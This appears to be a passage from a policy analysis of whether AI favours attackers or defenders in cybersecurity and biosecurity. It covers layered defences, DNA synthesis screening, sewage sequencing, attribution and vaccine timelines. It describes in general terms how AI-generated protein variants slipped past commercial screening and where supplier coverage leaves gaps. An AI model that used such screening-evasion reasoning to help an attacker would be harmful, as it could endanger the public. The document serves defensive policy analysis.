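Evidence from human searchers is less encouraging. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, and a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart that supports his view but doesn't settle the question. Both predate today's AI models. Overlap between what attackers and defenders find also doesn't help with flaws that defenders find but don't fix, and an attacker with a private technique might find the flaws that everyone else's tools miss.

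### When flaws keep arriving

The example also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones. If they add ten flaws each month and defenders fix a quarter of the open ones, the number open settles at about 40. AI that helped defenders fix half of them each month would bring this down to 20. If AI also helped programmers write twice as much code with the same rate of flaws, the number would go back up to 40. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find most of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear.

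Two recent models include the arrival of new flaws. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI quadruples both the rate at which flaws arrive and the rate of attack. Defensive resources stay the same, so it is unsurprising that the expected attack surface grows substantially. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds the possibility that attackers attract more attackers. It finds that when defenders divide their resources well, fewer attacks succeed, and attackers can attract others more strongly before their numbers grow out of control. These results show how the parts of the problem interact, but they depend on rates that the modellers chose.

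Covering everything could also be too expensive. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think-tank, points out that the most capable AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power each time somebody uses it. Defenders may be unable to afford to run it on all their systems, while an attacker can afford to run it on one promising part. In that case, AI could keep improving without defenders ever getting past the dangerous middle stretch. Falling prices would weaken this objection, though attackers would benefit from them too.

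Some organisations may not invest in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organisations that lag in security, notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps defenders only if companies make that investment. An attacker who invests a little will have the advantage over a company that invests nothing, even if the balance would favour defence at higher levels of investment.

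Some experimental evidence suggests that attackers do not always have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems and lost points if services went down. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service available, the difference between successful defences and initial break-ins was not statistically significant. The paper interprets this as near-parity, but there may also have been too few contests to detect a real advantage. The contests also put both sides under the same constraints, whereas a real hospital may take a long time to install a patch. Still, they show that AI defenders can compete with AI attackers in at least one realistic setting.

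### Several layers of defence

A defender who cannot make any single barrier reliable can put several in a row. If an attack has to pass three barriers that each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attempts get through. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If AI made attacks so easy that there were 1,000 attempts, the chance would rise to about 63%.

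Independence matters even more here than in finding flaws. Suppose that a single trick defeats all three layers in 1% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts then rises from 9.5% to about 67%. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 64%, but keeping three layers and making the trick work half as often would reduce it to about 45%. When layers share a weakness, fixing it can therefore help more than adding layers.

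RAND has proposed nine layers of defence against AI-enabled biological attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes them as managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attackers. Several of these could fail together if the attacker has a legitimate job in a laboratory, which gives them good reasons to ask an AI about viruses, order biological materials and use the equipment. If the allegation against Bruce Ivins in the anthrax case is right, he was an attacker of this kind. Masks and air filters are less likely to share this weakness because they work the same against any attacker. Layers of software defence could also fail together if the same AI model ran all of them and one kind of input made it fail.

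### Why biology is different from software

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and there are reasons to doubt that their result for software carries over. A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of machines over the internet, while a vaccine maker has to test its product on people, then manufacture and transport every dose, and somebody has to give it to each person who agrees to take it. Engineers can also rewrite a program to remove a flaw, which they can't do with human lungs.

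A contagious pathogen also spreads by itself, as Amodei stresses. Some malicious software does too, but the owner of an infected computer can often disconnect it, wipe it and restore the data from a backup.

Biological attackers can't try again as easily or as often as software attackers, which helps the defender. Each attempt requires them to obtain materials and do skilled physical work, and risks an accident or discovery. If three groups a year got as far as an attempt, the three independent layers above would leave about a 0.3% chance that any of them succeeded that year. AI helps attackers least with obtaining materials, so this barrier may last longer than the others. But a successful biological attack could do far more harm than a software attack, so the defender needs a much lower chance of failure.

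Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, argues that biology favours the attacker. He bases this on five differences between attack and defence identified by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, four of which help the attacker:

- **Speed.** Pathogens multiply and spread quickly, while vaccines and treatments take time to make and distribute.
- **Cost.** Making a small amount of something dangerous is much cheaper than making billions of vaccine doses.
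- **Choice.** An attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered one, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- **Tolerance for failure.** Attackers can keep trying until somebody catches or deters them, while defenders against a pandemic cannot afford to let even one attack through.

Fifth, defenders have more money and better facilities, and can mostly work in the open. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025), a summary of the same RAND paper, warns that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise more widely available.

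Moulange concludes that tools which help both sides equally, such as AI that designs proteins, are not good enough, because the attacker keeps these other advantages. General-purpose AI is mostly a tool of this kind, so the conclusion also matters for the broader hope of using AI in defence.

The four differences are real, but a score of four to one doesn't measure how large the attacker's advantage is. Speed matters less when equipment is already in place, or when a disease does not pass from person to person. The cost comparison is between one weapon and protection for everybody, but a rich society can afford to spend far more than a small group. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would also pay back part of their cost by reducing ordinary disease.

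The attacker's wide choice of pathogens is a serious problem for vaccines, which usually protect against only one disease or a few related ones. It is less of a problem for defences that work against many pathogens at once, such as air disinfection, which Turner lists among the ways to shift the balance towards defence. The argument about failure is the most overstated, because defenders do not have to stop every release if they can keep an outbreak small, for instance by protecting enough people that each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Defenders may therefore not have to reach everyone, which makes Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition about covering every point easier to satisfy in biology than it first appears.

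So Moulange is probably right about today's biology, in which the main defence against a new virus is a vaccine that arrives months later. His argument is weaker as a claim that biology must always favour attackers. Building owners could in principle install air filters throughout a city, much as a large army can cover a whole front. Until they do, cheaper biological design helps attackers more. Biology may therefore now be on the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve that favours attack, with no guarantee of reaching the part that favours defence.

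Speaking of one offence-defence balance for all of biology can also be misleading. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the balance depends on who is attacking whom and for what purpose. In one of its examples, a country builds impenetrable border walls, which makes a neighbour more willing to use biological weapons against it because the disease is less likely to spread back across the border. The essay calls the assumption that defensive inventions make everyone safer "naive defensive acceleration". Most of its examples concern rival states, and it accepts that society can treat itself as the defender against a lone bioterrorist, so its objections are weaker for attacks by small groups.

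### From a defensive tool to a defence

Moulange proposes three steps for defensive acceleration. First, governments should choose the areas that matter most and identify technologies in them that favour defence. Second, they should pursue differential technological development, as Bostrom proposed. Third, they should make sure that defenders use the results.

To choose between technologies, he recommends questions from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and former head of a US intelligence research agency. Matheny would ask how long it would take a rival state, or a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources, to turn a new technology into a weapon. Honest answers would rule out some projects that sound defensive, although the answers are guesses about technology that nobody has built.

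Moulange's example of a technology that favours defence is microbial forensics, which can show whether someone engineered an organism and perhaps which laboratory it came from. He says such tools give attackers no advantage and would deter them. But because forensics protects mainly through deterrence, it seems more useful against states and their laboratories than against lone attackers. It could still help the police stop a surviving attacker from trying again.

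Moulange's third step is the most convincing. He wants developers to consult defenders early, give them prototypes and run randomised trials to measure whether expert defenders do better with the tool. Researchers often announce that a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need it, know about it or can fit it into their work. An unused tool gives no more protection than finding a software flaw without fixing it. The trials would also fill a gap in the evidence. Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helps novices in a laboratory, which is weak evidence of how much it helps the professionals who would have to respond to an attack.

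He admits that he skips the hardest part, turning a prototype into something people can use on a large scale. His steps would produce better tools and more evidence about them, but would not by themselves put a filter in every building.

### Has technology ever changed the balance?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) thinks people worry too much about shifts in the balance between attack and defence. He finds that the share of the world's population killed in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even as armies moved from swords and horses to tanks and bombers. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable change in biological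 attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

His explanation for the stability is that attackers usually have to defend themselves too. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also threatens its users. He added a second explanation in *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* (2024). If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any effective defence that costs less than the carrier. The more a new weapon could destroy, the more its potential victims can afford to spend on stopping it, so the balance partly corrects itself.

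This helps correct predictions that imagine a new weapon but assume nothing else changes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe are also somewhat sympathetic to scepticism about forecasts, recalling that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender.

That war also shows why deaths are a poor measure of the balance. The defender's advantage led to years of trench warfare and enormous numbers of deaths. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to Tabarrok, points out that strong defences can make wars longer and therefore deadlier, so a flat death rate could hide large changes in the balance. Encryption is a clear example of a large change, in this case towards the defender. During the Second World War, Allied codebreakers could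 read many German messages, but today anyone can download free encryption that even governments probably cannot break directly.

The reply also argues that a temporary advantage can do permanent harm, since a people wiped out by a stronger neighbour gain nothing if the balance returns to normal a century later. The average is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because the worst wars have become deadlier even though the average has no clear trend. Tabarrok's data show no wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 before 1600, but several per century afterwards. A commenter on the reply suggests that this may be because later wars involved more of the world at once, rather than because weapons became more destructive.

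The record on biological attacks is even less informative because they are so rare. A decade without a major attack would happen about 90% of the time if the chance of one were 1% a year, and still about 60% of the time if technology had raised that chance to 5%. Cheap sequencing also did not remove the barriers that had stopped earlier attackers, because reading a genome is much easier than building a virus.

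Tabarrok's explanations apply poorly to small groups. A sect or a lone attacker has no territory to hold afterwards, so it has much less reason to fear its own weapon. The aircraft carrier example also works only if a defence exists, there is time to build it, and whoever would suffer the loss will pay for it. A navy that loses a carrier bears the loss itself, but when a building owner decides not to buy filters, most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the balance between attack and defence in computer security will depend partly on who can use AI models, what research is funded and what standards apply to deployment. Those choices probably matter more in biology, where the correction Tabarrok describes is weaker.

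## Can AI help block or detect a biological attack early?

Defenders can interfere with a biological attack in three ways before treatment begins. Suppliers can refuse to sell the attacker genetic material, health agencies can notice the disease while few people have it, and investigators can find whoever released it.

RAND built its nine-layer strategy of August 2026 around attacks at least ten times the scale of Covid-19, which caused about seven million confirmed deaths. In a podcast from RAND (2026), the strategy's lead author, the biologist Steph Guerra, points out that disasters of that size have already occurred naturally. The influenza of 1918 killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in under two years. She thinks AI could make another such disaster more likely by helping people acquire a weapon, by helping them get around the controls on materials, and by designing agents that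 do not exist in nature. Together, the nine layers should make every stage of such an attack harder.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often buy DNA from companies, which make it from a sequence sent as a computer file and post it to them. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemically synthesised material, which showed that this service could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software that DNA companies could use if they wished.

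The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think-tank, points out that an order for synthetic DNA shows what somebody wants and who they are. Synthesis screening checks both. Software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews any worrying match. Many matches are innocent, because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones and vaccine researchers need pathogen genes. The company's staff therefore also try to confirm that the customer exists, works where they claim to and has a plausible reason for the order.

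The sequence check works best when a dangerous order resembles something already in the database. AI tools for protein design make that resemblance less certain, because they can propose proteins that differ from a known one but might still behave like it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on screening in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used openly available AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. The systems failed to detect thousands of the variants.

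The team then worked with the screening companies to upgrade the software. In a second trial, the upgraded tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, reports GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. The improvement is hard to express as a single number because "thousands" out of 75,000 could mean a few per cent or a large share. That figure also counts all the variants, while the 97% applies only to the ones that worried the team most. The study was done entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of those the software missed would have been harmful.

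Encouragingly, defenders found and repaired the weakness themselves. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who co-wrote the study, concludes on his page about *The Paraphrase Project* that updated software can flag dangerous proteins even after AI has altered their sequences. The update protects only the companies that install it.

It also deals only with altered versions of proteins that are already on a list. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks the greater challenge is predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* similarly criticises fixed lists and warns that current efforts to expand them could quickly fall behind. The obvious remedy is to judge a sequence by what it would do instead of what it resembles. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer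 Center, recommends requiring such function-based checks by law.

AI has most to add to screening in predicting what unfamiliar proteins do, a task suited to the same kind of model that designs new ones. This is harder than matching sequences to known threats. A function-based check has to catch dangerous sequences without being so strict that it holds up a lot of medical research. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) suggests letting screeners examine the records that design software keeps as well as the sequence itself. A record of how somebody arrived at a design might reveal a purpose that the finished sequence does not.

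### Suppliers and machines that nobody checks

Better screening software can't catch a dangerous order that a company never screens. Screening costs money, so companies that skip it can undercut competitors that screen.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* proposes targets for fixing this. More than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The deadline is 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) by Joshua, Janika and Tessa of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that helped write the plan.

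Even these targets would leave a sizeable gap. If 80% of companies screened orders, and 90% of those did it well, a dangerous order sent to a company picked at random would meet an effective check 72% of the time. A buyer who knew which companies to avoid would evade checks much more often, so IFP also wants policies and public disclosures to keep buyers uncertain about this. Reporting suspicious orders to the police matters too, because it makes each attempt risky, whereas a buyer whose order is only refused loses very little.

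Benchtop synthesisers are a separate problem because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the individual orders. Joshua and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on the security of DNA synthesis as a whole, even though many biosecurity plans depend on it.

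The US government tightened its rules on synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new White House policy, under which anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers. Suppliers must use screening software verified by NIST, the national standards institute. They must also check their customers, report orders that raise unresolved concerns and keep records for at least eight years. With limited exceptions, a benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. NIST will test the screeners and suppliers itself, whereas the earlier system relied on companies to vouch for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding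 for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy comes fully into force in October 2027. Its main weakness is that it covers only recipients of federal funding. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside it, and a sect or a lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal research grant. The policy will therefore do most to restrain people inside established institutions. It will affect small groups elsewhere only if suppliers find it simpler to screen everybody, which NTI says nothing requires them to do. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on continued funding from Congress.

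A law could cover the private market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 29 January. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules, and AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes its approach as comprehensive, mandatory screening. The Senate sent it to its commerce committee. On 31 August, House members introduced a related bill, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists as still in committee. Neither had become law by mid-November. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. They would have to reintroduce the legislation, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

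Lack of support does not seem to be the obstacle to mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for a law requiring it, alongside leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Industries rarely ask for rules that cost them money, but a universal rule would also stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum partly to this industry support, and warns of gridlock in Congress and of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

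An American law would not bind suppliers that sell only in other countries. Hopkins notes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign companies had to screen in order to sell to American customers. The United States has about 40% of the global synthetic biology market, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, so many suppliers would have a strong reason to comply. But an attacker might need only one supplier that doesn't want American business.

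Joshua and colleagues, who are among the strongest supporters of screening, write that it could become less robust than they had hoped, and that they would then give it lower priority. They are already starting work on other places where a misuser might appear, including automated laboratories and companies that run experiments for a fee. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) similarly calls for adaptive monitoring of every point where a digital design could become physical material. Screening also cannot stop insiders, like the alleged anthrax attacker, who already have access to dangerous material at work.

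### Looking for an unknown disease

Coller, an RNA biologist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that if an attacker gets through, the first warning may be patients falling ill. Doctors might take a while to realise those patients have something new. Most medical tests look for one pathogen or a short list of them, so an unfamiliar one can produce a series of negative results.

Metagenomic sequencing avoids this by reading all the genetic material in a sample. A laboratory extracts the DNA or RNA, and a sequencing machine reads it as millions or billions of short fragments, called reads. Software then works out where each read probably came from.

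One sample of sewage can cover many thousands of people, including those who feel well and would never visit a clinic. But nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, so a new human virus might account for only a tiny fraction of the sequencing reads. Swabs from patients usually contain much more of the virus, but they cover only the people someone chooses to test. Pooling swabs from many people is a compromise between the two.

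Software can flag a suspicious sequence by matching it to a known pathogen or by finding signs of engineering, such as genetic material from a known virus joined to something that does not belong there. It can also track every sequence over time and raise an alert when one grows exponentially, as a spreading infection would. This last method does not require knowing what the pathogen looks like, but it only works once the growth is visible. AI models trained on many genomes may help with unmatched sequences by estimating what kind of organism they came from. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the start-up Radical Numerics claims that its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

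The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a SecureBio project, has searched real sewage for signs of genetic engineering. *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses With Metagenomic Sequencing* (Kaufman, 2024) describes the results. From 35 billion pairs of reads, the software produced 14 alerts for a person to review. Thirteen were false alarms that staff could quickly dismiss, and one was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. Jeff Kaufman, who works on the project, gave as his best guess that a system costing about $1.5 million a year could detect an engineered virus before it had infected 0.2% of the people in the monitored areas, or 2,000 people in a city of a million. This assumes that people would shed the virus as they shed the Covid-19 virus.

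Fourteen alerts is very few for so much data, which suggests that false alarms need not overwhelm the staff. The 0.2% figure is much less certain, because nobody has released an engineered virus to measure it against. If people shed less of the virus into sewage, it would spread further before anyone noticed.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and cost

Finding an outbreak earlier means finding it when fewer people are infected, and that takes more sequencing. As a rough approximation:

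expected reads from the pathogen = N × c × p

Here N is the total number of reads, p is the share of the population recently infected, and c depends on how much of the pathogen people shed and how well the laboratory recovers it. To get the same number of pathogen reads from an outbreak half the size, the laboratory has to double N. If infections double every four days, doubling the sequencing brings the warning forward by only four days, and ten times as much sequencing brings it forward by about 13. Falling prices help, but at any given price, each further four days of warning doubles the cost of sequencing.

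Defenders could instead make the software more sensitive, so that it raises an alert after fewer reads, but this would cause more false alarms. Suppose 100 sites each run one test a day and one test in a thousand gives a false alarm, or about 37 a year in total. If real attacks came once a decade, there would be more than 350 false alarms for each real attack, and officials would soon learn to ignore the alerts. A follow-up test that wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in a hundred would cut false alarms to about one every three years. But if the follow-up took two days, infections would grow by about 41% in that time at this rate of spread.

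AI can help with this trade-off by doing the first review of each alert, which is skilled and repetitive work. A programme could then investigate weaker signals. AI helps much less with most of the work of a surveillance network, which is collecting samples, transporting them, running the machines and funding the network every year.

### What two weeks are worth

The reason to pay for early warning is that epidemics grow exponentially at first. If infections double every four days, then acting 14 days sooner means acting when the number of infections is smaller by a factor of:

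2^(14/4) = 2^3.5 ≈ 11.3

The city that acts at 2,000 infections would otherwise have faced about 23,000, roughly 11 times as many. This ratio depends heavily on how fast the disease spreads. It would be only 3.4 if infections doubled every eight days, and 128 if they doubled every two days.

Contact tracers who could cope with 2,000 cases might be overwhelmed by 23,000, so an early start can decide whether containment is possible. But the calculation doesn't cover what happens after the warning. If officials do nothing effective, the epidemic will spread as it would have without the warning, though vaccine makers could still use the two weeks' notice.

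The same calculation applies to every other delay. Getting results eight days sooner helps as much as buying four times as much sequencing, and faster couriers may well be cheaper than the extra sequencing. A government that takes two weeks to decide whether to believe an alert loses all the time that early detection gained.

Belfer's report concentrates on these organisational gaps. It recommends a nationwide monitoring system with legal requirements for how much of the country it covers and how quickly it detects threats. The system would rely on sewage surveillance and metagenomic sequencing, and sequencing companies would get long-term federal contracts. To keep funding in place between emergencies, the report proposes a dedicated fund with automatic triggers and matching grants for states and cities. Another Belfer Center report calls American outbreak detection "too reactive". The first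 report's ideas are sensible ways to turn a pilot project into a defence, but they are still only proposals, and their value would depend on somebody being ready to act on the alerts.

### Tracing the attacker

Once investigators have the pathogen's genome, they can compare it with known strains and look for evidence that somebody engineered it. Genetic engineering attribution is the attempt to identify who did so. Laboratories tend to reuse the same parts and methods, and a machine-learning model can learn these habits from designs whose makers are known.

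*A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley et al., 2020) describes a model that was right about 70% of the time on test data when identifying which of more than 1,300 laboratories had engineered a DNA sequence. The model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, so investigators could weigh its answer against other evidence. In a later public competition, described in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook et al., 2022), the best entries improved on earlier models by about ten percentage points.

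A model that is wrong about one time in five can shorten a list of suspects, but its answer should not be the basis for a conviction in court or retaliation by a government. The tests were also easier than a real investigation. They used plasmids, small loops of DNA that laboratories routinely share, and the true maker was always among the candidates. A small group that has never shared a design would not be on the list. If an attacker released a natural pathogen, there would be no engineering to examine.

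AI may also make attribution harder. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has warned that AI could design agents that existing attribution methods can't trace, though it thinks AI can also help those methods keep pace, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the discussion. Belfer's report proposes a national reference library of engineering signatures from laboratories known to work with dangerous pathogens, and AI tools that can recognise agents designed largely by AI. It also recommends turning FELIX, a US intelligence research programme on detecting engineered organisms, into a permanent service.

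Much of the interest in attribution comes from people who hope to deter states, even though biological attacks are harder to trace than nuclear ones, as the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* notes. CGSR (2026), the summary of a workshop held by the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports renewed Pentagon interest in a deterrence strategy suited to biological weapons. The summary gives timely detection and attribution a central place because most experts expect an attacker to act covertly, and it says that AI can help with both. National Defense University's *Biodeterrence in an Era of Convergent Threats* also treats accurate attribution as necessary for effective deterrence.

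Small groups are harder to deter this way. Belfer's library would mainly deter scientists in established laboratories, who have careers and freedom to lose and whose work would be in the database. It is therefore a reasonable defence against someone like the alleged anthrax attacker, but it would be less effective against a self-taught cell with no scientific record, and it would not deter people who expect to die.

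Order records might be more useful than design habits for identifying such a group. If suppliers keep records for eight years, investigators who have the pathogen's genome could search for whoever bought matching pieces, even if the buyer had never published anything. The search would depend on those records, which is another reason to extend the American rules to private customers.

Belfer calls its overall approach "deterrence by resilience", which means discouraging attackers by making them expect to fail rather than by threatening to punish them. Axios reports that RAND's strategy also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. But early warning can provide only part of this deterrence, because attackers have little reason to doubt they will succeed if a city can detect a new disease but can't protect people from it.

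## Can AI speed up vaccines, treatments and physical protection?

Once a new disease is spreading, health workers can fight it with medical countermeasures: vaccines, drugs, antibodies and diagnostic tests. Most of these have to match the pathogen, whereas masks, clean air and ultraviolet light work against a wide range of airborne germs. The most obvious use of AI is designing medicines, but design was one of the quickest steps in the Covid-19 response.

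### From a genome to a protected population

Vaccine makers use the pathogen's genome to choose an antigen, the part of the pathogen that the immune system will learn to attack. They test a candidate vaccine in the laboratory and in animals. Human trials usually begin with a few dozen healthy volunteers, to look for side effects (phase 1). They continue with hundreds of people (phase 2) and end with thousands, to find out whether vaccinated people fall ill less often (phase 3). A regulator then decides whether to authorise the vaccine, factories make it, and health workers give it to people willing to take it.

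Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is an international body that funds vaccine development. Regulators approved the first vaccines within 326 days of the virus's genome being sequenced, according to *Pandemic preparedness and response*, a survey of experts. The table counts days from 11 January 2020, just after the genome became public. The last column is a rough judgement.

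| Step | When it happened for Covid-19 | How much AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 36 hours (Moderna) | A lot, but there is little time left to save |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Before and during the first human trials | Somewhat, by discarding weak candidates sooner |
| Human trials | Days 65 to 310 (Moderna, to first phase 3 results) | Slightly, mostly in planning and analysis |
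| Authorisation | Day 326 (Pfizer and BioNTech, UK); day 342 (Moderna, US) | Somewhat, by preparing and checking documents |
| Manufacture | Alongside the trials | Somewhat, by raising output and catching faults |
| Distribution and uptake | From day 332 | Slightly, by planning deliveries |

Human trials took 245 (72%) of the 342 days between the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome and the US authorisation of Moderna's vaccine. If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, the vaccine would have been authorised a day and a half sooner.

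Phase 3 trials are slow because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. Moderna recruited about 30,000 volunteers and gave half of them a placebo. Its first analysis came after 95 volunteers had caught Covid-19, 90 in the placebo group and five in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 94% of cases (1 − 5/90). AI can't make those infections happen sooner, though it might help researchers choose trial sites where an outbreak is about to grow.

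AI could save more time if it could predict protection from early blood tests, because researchers would then need weeks instead of months. Andy Pollard, who directs the Oxford Vaccine Group, thinks AI tools could predict immune responses, according to MyJoyOnline's *'World-first' vaccine designed by artificial intelligence*. But researchers would first have to compare the predictions with real infections, and there would be none for a new disease.

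### What AI-designed medicines have shown so far

A computer's prediction that a protein will bind to a virus is weak evidence that the protein will work as a treatment. Kaelber's figure in War on the Rocks, that about half of AI-designed binding proteins now work, is stronger evidence because it concerns real-life results. Besides binding to the virus, an antibody drug has to block infection, last long enough in the body and do no serious harm. Kaelber expects AI biology tools to produce cures before they produce weapons, but the evidence from human trials is limited so far.

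The University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax developed the first AI-designed antigen to be tested in people. According to Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*, the team used machine learning to analyse the genetic sequences of sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19. They then produced a single antigen meant to protect against the whole group, including future variants. In a phase 1 trial, 39 healthy adults received two doses four weeks apart.

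The vaccine raised no safety concerns, but its effect on the immune system was modest and varied between people. Antibodies that neutralise the Delta and Omicron variants of Covid-19 rose slightly, while activity against the original strain and the first SARS virus was limited. Geo News' *In a first, 'universal vaccine' designed by AI* (2026) reports that the Cambridge team acknowledged the data do not show a robust rise above participants' existing antibody levels. Everyone in the trial had already had two or three Covid-19 vaccinations, and many people were catching Omicron at the time, so a real effect would have been hard to see. A second trial, with about 200 people, should give a clearer answer.

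The trial ran from late 2021 to 2023, and the results came out in June 2026. It is therefore little help in judging the design tools of 2026, but it shows how long a candidate can spend in testing after the design is finished. Pollard finds the team's animal results compelling but warns that years of infections have shaped human immune systems in ways that laboratory mice cannot reproduce.

If a vaccine of this kind worked, it would do more for defence than a faster design process. Researchers could test it and health workers could give it before an attack, so most of the steps in the table would not have to happen during the emergency. An attacker could still choose a pathogen from another group, so defenders would need several such vaccines.

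Drugs are further behind. The *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0*, in which the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) tracks progress on countermeasures, calls treatments a critical gap. Funding for them is falling, and most candidate countermeasures of all kinds stall at phase 1, so more designs from AI would do little good by themselves.

### The 100-day target

In 2021 CEPI proposed that the world should be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat, about a third of the time it took for Covid-19. The G7 and G20 have backed the idea.

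Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, modelled the effect of having a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days in 180 countries, excluding China. They moved the start of vaccination 232 days earlier, to 20 April 2020, and kept each country's roll-out otherwise the same. In the model, this prevented 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021 (95% credible interval 7.70 to 8.68 million). Adding more manufacturing and stronger health systems raised the number to 11.01 million.

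The main estimate assumes that governments would have kept the same restrictions in place for as long as they actually did. If governments had lifted restrictions earlier because people were vaccinated, the vaccine would have prevented 5.76 million deaths, and countries would have gained an average of about 70 days without restrictions. Both results also assume that doses of an effective vaccine would have been ready to give on day 100. CEPI helped fund the study, but the funders had no part in designing or writing it.

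Low-income countries gained least from speed alone, accounting for only 260,000 of the deaths prevented. More than 40 countries had vaccinated less than 20% of their people by the end of 2021. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, an earlier modelling study, estimates that reaching 20% would have increased the number of deaths prevented in low-income countries by 45%. In *The 100 Days Mission*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, Barnsley says the target involves more than developing vaccines faster.

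An epidemic in 2026 has tested the target. On 17 May the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. There was no approved vaccine against it. In *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, an interview CEPI published during the response, a CEPI staff member said new vaccines were unlikely to be ready in 100 days.

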